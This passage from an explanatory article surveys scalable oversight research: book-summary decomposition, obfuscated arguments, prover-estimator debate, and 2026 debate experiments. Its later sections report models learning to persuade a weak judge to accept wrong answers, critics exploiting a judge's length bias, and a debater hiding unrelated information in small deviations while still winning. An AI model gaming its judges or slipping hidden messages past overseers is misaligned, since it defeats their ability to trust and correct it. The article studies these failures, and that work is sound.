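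Wu and colleagues had considered asking labelers to judge each summary against the original part of the book, with the lower-level summaries as an aid. This would have been closer to RRM, and labelers could have gone back to the book when something looked wrong. The team found the idea appealing but chose the simpler version, partly because GPT-3 could process so little text at once.

### How good the summaries were

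For the main test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads. GPT-3 had not seen these books in training, which mattered because its summaries drew on knowledge from training as well as the text. When the researchers changed many of the names in a *Harry Potter* book, for example, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's.

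On average, the best model's summaries were far worse than human-written ones. But over 5 percent of them scored 6 out of 7, which OpenAI described as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15 percent scored 5. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and labelers reported that it mixed up characters and missed the essence of many stories. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

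The team trained some models on tasks from the whole tree and others only on the first subtree (the first 10 to 13 chunks of a book and the task that combined them). Training on only the first subtree worked about as well. This is encouraging because it suggests people can supervise a small part of a long task and the model can apply what it learns to the rest. But it also means human feedback on the higher levels, where help with evaluation should matter most, brought no clear benefit.

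The last large model the team trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggested several reasons why the higher levels were hard to train, including a lack of tuning and a poor choice of training tasks, but they had no good explanation for the drop in quality and couldn't rule out a bug.

Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step, which they attributed to mistakes accumulating on the way up. Labelers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This drop in agreement bears more directly on RRM, because it shows that poor work at one level made the training signal less reliable at the next. Improvements also carried upward, as more training on the chunks generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. The experiment doesn't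 show how fast errors would grow in RRM itself, because its labelers weren't judging against the original book.

### Tasks that do not split cleanly

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model had only the chunk containing the passage and some earlier summaries, and wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage".

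This mistake is evidence against splitting books in a fixed way, but it doesn't show that summarizing can't be split. A model able to generate a question about what the man wanted, or to read the whole chapter, might have interpreted the passage correctly. Other information is harder to recover. In a mystery, a detail may seem trivial until the last chapter. Wu and colleagues also describe a novel in which love or resentment grows through many small hints. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can be missing from the final summary. They doubted that a learned way of splitting the task would solve every such problem.

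In a small side experiment, the researchers added a question about the book to every step of the process and told the model to answer it if it could, or otherwise to summarize anything relevant. By their own count, the final texts correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This method required knowing what to ask and running the whole process again for each question. Someone who suspects that a character is growing resentful can have the model look for signs of it in every chapter, but a person who has read only the chapter summaries may have no reason to suspect it. An incomplete list of criteria would cause the same problem in RRM.

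Leike raised a different difficulty in his 2019 interview. RRM needs a bottom level at which a person can judge the work directly, and he doubted that moral philosophy has one. Helpers could report whether a book on the subject was original or interesting, but he didn't know how anyone would evaluate whether it had changed people's values for the better.

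## What later scalable oversight research kept and changed

Later researchers most often kept amplification's use of AI to help human evaluators. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. The same year, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested AI help with "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Experimenters pick a task on which a model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts, let the non-experts work with the model, and score the results against the experts' answers. Bowman's participants, who could chat with an unreliable assistant, did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. Researchers can use sandwiching to test any scheme for helping evaluators, so its use isn't evidence that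 a scheme descends from amplification. Bowman gave better evidence of descent in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, where he described his work on debate as "a fork of a longer-standing series of ideas in alignment", especially "AI safety via debate".

Weak-to-strong generalization, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2023, has no amplification step, because nothing helps the weak evaluator produce better labels than it could alone. A weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The hope is that the stronger model already understands the task well enough to learn to do it correctly instead of copying the mistakes. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the training was adjusted to reinforce GPT-4's own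 confident answers. The researchers included Leike and Wu, who had both worked on OpenAI's book summaries.

Everything then depends on how the strong model generalizes, and Irving is wary of relying on that. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow, which had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. After the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers were still not racist, but it would write racist poems. Irving said that he and Amodei, his co-author on debate, had already disagreed about generalization at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behavior would stay good as it was scaled up. Sparrow was far weaker than current models, and Irving accepts that better models may generalize better, but he points out that nobody has evidence from a superintelligent model.

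### Errors that nobody can find

In a 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano described a problem with helping the evaluator, the obfuscated argument. It emerged from debates about physics problems that Barnes had organized at OpenAI. According to Irving, Barnes found and fixed one way after another for a dishonest player to win, until she reached one she could not fix. The dishonest player would give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, though neither player knew where. The honest player could only object that something seemed off, and the dishonest player would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out.

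As a small example, suppose Alice claims that 8,633, which is 89 times 97, is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she only has to show that nothing from 2 to 92 divides it. She splits this claim into one for each half of the range, then keeps splitting until each subclaim covers a single number. Bob has run a quick test that proves 8,633 isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. He knows that one of Alice's subclaims is false, but unless he can factor the number, he has to guess which one, and a random guess lands on 89 only about once in 90 tries. If he picks any other number, the judge does the division and finds that Alice was right about it.

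Bob could try all the divisions for a number this small. If the number had several hundred digits, neither player may be able to find the factor, while Alice's argument would still take almost no effort to make. Bob could still win this debate by explaining his test to the judge, but the honest players in the physics debates often had no such shortcut.

Changing how the judge treats Bob's suspicion doesn't solve the problem. If Bob loses whenever he can't find the flaw, Alice can win with obfuscated arguments. If suspicion alone is enough for him to win, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Amplification, which has no opponent, also fails here. Each copy of the model would report that its own small range contains no factor. Nearly all would be right, but the person combining their replies would wrongly conclude that the number is prime.

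Splitting up an obfuscated argument isolates the error in one small piece, as these schemes require, but nobody can find that piece. Irving told 80,000 Hours that any scalable oversight method can therefore produce wrong answers.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires Bob to find the error. It works as follows:

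1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose Alice's argument has a hundred steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives every step a 99 percent chance of being true. Together his estimates imply one expected error, which is enough to reject her conclusion. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she bets at Bob's odds that a given step is true, she wins one point 99 times out of 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Not knowing where the flaw is protected her in ordinary debate, but here it prevents her from beating Bob's estimates.

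In ordinary recursive debate, a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force the honest one to solve an intractable problem. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that in their version, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent.

One assumption is that when Alice's claim is true, she knows how to answer the subclaims correctly. Another is that her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. Suppose all hundred steps are true, but Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. His estimates again imply that there is probably an error somewhere, and Alice can't show that any of them is off by more than one percentage point. She therefore needs an argument that holds up under slight doubt about every step, perhaps because it draws on several independent pieces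 of evidence, rather than one that fails if any step is wrong.

The proof doesn't show how many important questions have stable arguments. In 2026 Irving, who helped design the protocol, told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that nobody could yet prove that any scalable oversight method works, even in a toy model of superintelligent AI.

### Debate experiments in 2026

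Most experiments with AI debaters have been too short to show whether this problem would arise. Irving said that models' accuracy decays after a few turns of back-and-forth reasoning, whereas people can debate for hours. Researchers have instead tested whether a weak judge does better with a short debate than without one, and the early results were mixed. Debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the text under discussion and the debaters could quote from it, and it helped less when the judge could read everything.

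Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the second situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They didn't train any debaters, but tested whether debate would make a judge's verdicts more accurate, since developers could use those verdicts as rewards. A model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer. After both had argued their positions, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the first model argued for its answer without a critic.

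The table shows how much the judge's score changed when a critic took part. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. The two middle columns show how many problems each model could solve alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
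| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. The size of the first gain depended on the prompt, and was 7.3 points with a simpler one. A more capable debater was not enough for debate to help, since the second Qwen pair had a wider gap in ability than the first but debate didn't help it significantly. In both pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. These judges also checked the answers much less often after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because there were only five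 pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

Where debate helped, the main benefit was that judges accepted wrong answers less often, with the rate falling by 7 to 10 points. This would matter in training, because rewarding a model for wrong answers reinforces bad reasoning. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The successful part of the procedure was therefore closer to the critiques of Saunders and colleagues than to the long debates that Irving and colleagues had analyzed in 2018.

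Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge didn't learn during training, so the model being trained could discover the judge's weaknesses and keep exploiting them.

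The same model played both sides, solving a problem as Alice and criticizing the solution as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, Alice presented her solution without a critic. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in a third condition that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

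| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain was only two points, but the difference after accuracy peaked was more important. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and her accuracy held up. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

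In another test, Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge. The model learned to fool it sooner, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training. They made no difference in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, but that experiment didn't test their value for training.

These results depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, Bob wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, even when Alice was right, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 ended with a critic that used spurious objections to exploit the judge, although the accuracy of the solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default when debaters train without restrictions. This is evidence against a general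 version of the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. With Bob's judge, the claim held only after the researchers limited the length of his critiques, which also kept him from explaining complicated objections properly.

### Winning with true statements

Both experiments measured whether the judge reached the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win with a correct verdict and still pursue another aim. A correct answer usually has many true arguments in its favor, and a debater can choose the ones that serve that aim. In the vacation debate that Irving and colleagues described, Alice could make an honest case for Alaska using only facts that also favored a particular airline.

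Their proof concerns an earlier protocol in which Alice reports the probability of each step in a long computation. Bob can challenge a report, and the judge then checks whether it is close enough to the truth. Suppose the correct probability is 50 percent and the judge accepts reports very near it. Alice can report slightly more than 50 percent if some unrelated fact is true and slightly less if it is false. One report reveals almost nothing about that fact, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If each deviation is small enough, Alice is no more likely to lose.

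Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also look for deviations that persist across several rounds. This makes the strategy harder to use, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't guarantee that the debate conveys nothing else. The result shows that rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough to prevent this behavior, though it comes from a formal model and doesn't show that trained debaters would behave this way. A helper in recursive reward modeling would be similarly free to choose which true observations to report.

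### Yudkowsky, Irving and Christiano in 2026

Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of mainstream plans for AI alignment, debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. In *Transcript*, the forum user gustaf (2026) records that each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject, and the other raised a hand to show how much he disagreed. When Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", Irving signaled strong disagreement.

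In the assessment that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky gave reasons for doubting amplification in particular. He questioned whether many well-behaved copies, each seeing only a small piece of a problem, would add up to a well-behaved whole. He also expected a model that imitates people to do so imperfectly, and thought its errors might be dangerous. Obfuscated arguments lend some support to the first objection, since the combined answer can be wrong even when every copy does its own part reasonably.

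Irving doesn't think current methods are good enough either. He told 80,000 Hours that the time to slow down AI development was "now". He described the leading companies' plans as a mix of character training, monitoring and scalable oversight, in which models help to supervise their successors. He said a perfectly aligned superintelligence could probably supervise the training of earlier models safely, but developers have to start with the weaker models. It is uncertain whether good behavior would survive at every step, and Christiano found the same uncertainty in his inductive argument for amplification.

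Unlike Yudkowsky, Irving thinks researchers can make progress on such problems before superintelligence exists. Resolution, the organization he co-founded, plans to look for obstacles using mathematical models and small experiments, work out which training methods overcome them, and advise AI companies on what to try at full scale. A good example for his view is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes found by having people debate, before language models could have revealed it. The discovery led to a new protocol with a proof behind it. But Yudkowsky could point out that six years after Barnes and Christiano described the problem, Irving himself says there is no good solution.

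Christiano sees even less time for this research. In an interview published in November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while their abilities are increasing rapidly.

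The summary doesn't mention amplification, but that doesn't mean Christiano has given up on the idea, because recursive reward modeling and debate are supposed to provide a better grader. He isn't obviously less optimistic either, since in 2017 he gave amplification's basic strategy even odds at best.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano heads, is pursuing a different approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives one researcher's account of it. ARC hopes to track the structure a model acquires during training, use it to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The method is meant to work even if the model has never failed in a test, and it doesn't require a person to judge the model's answers, with or without help.
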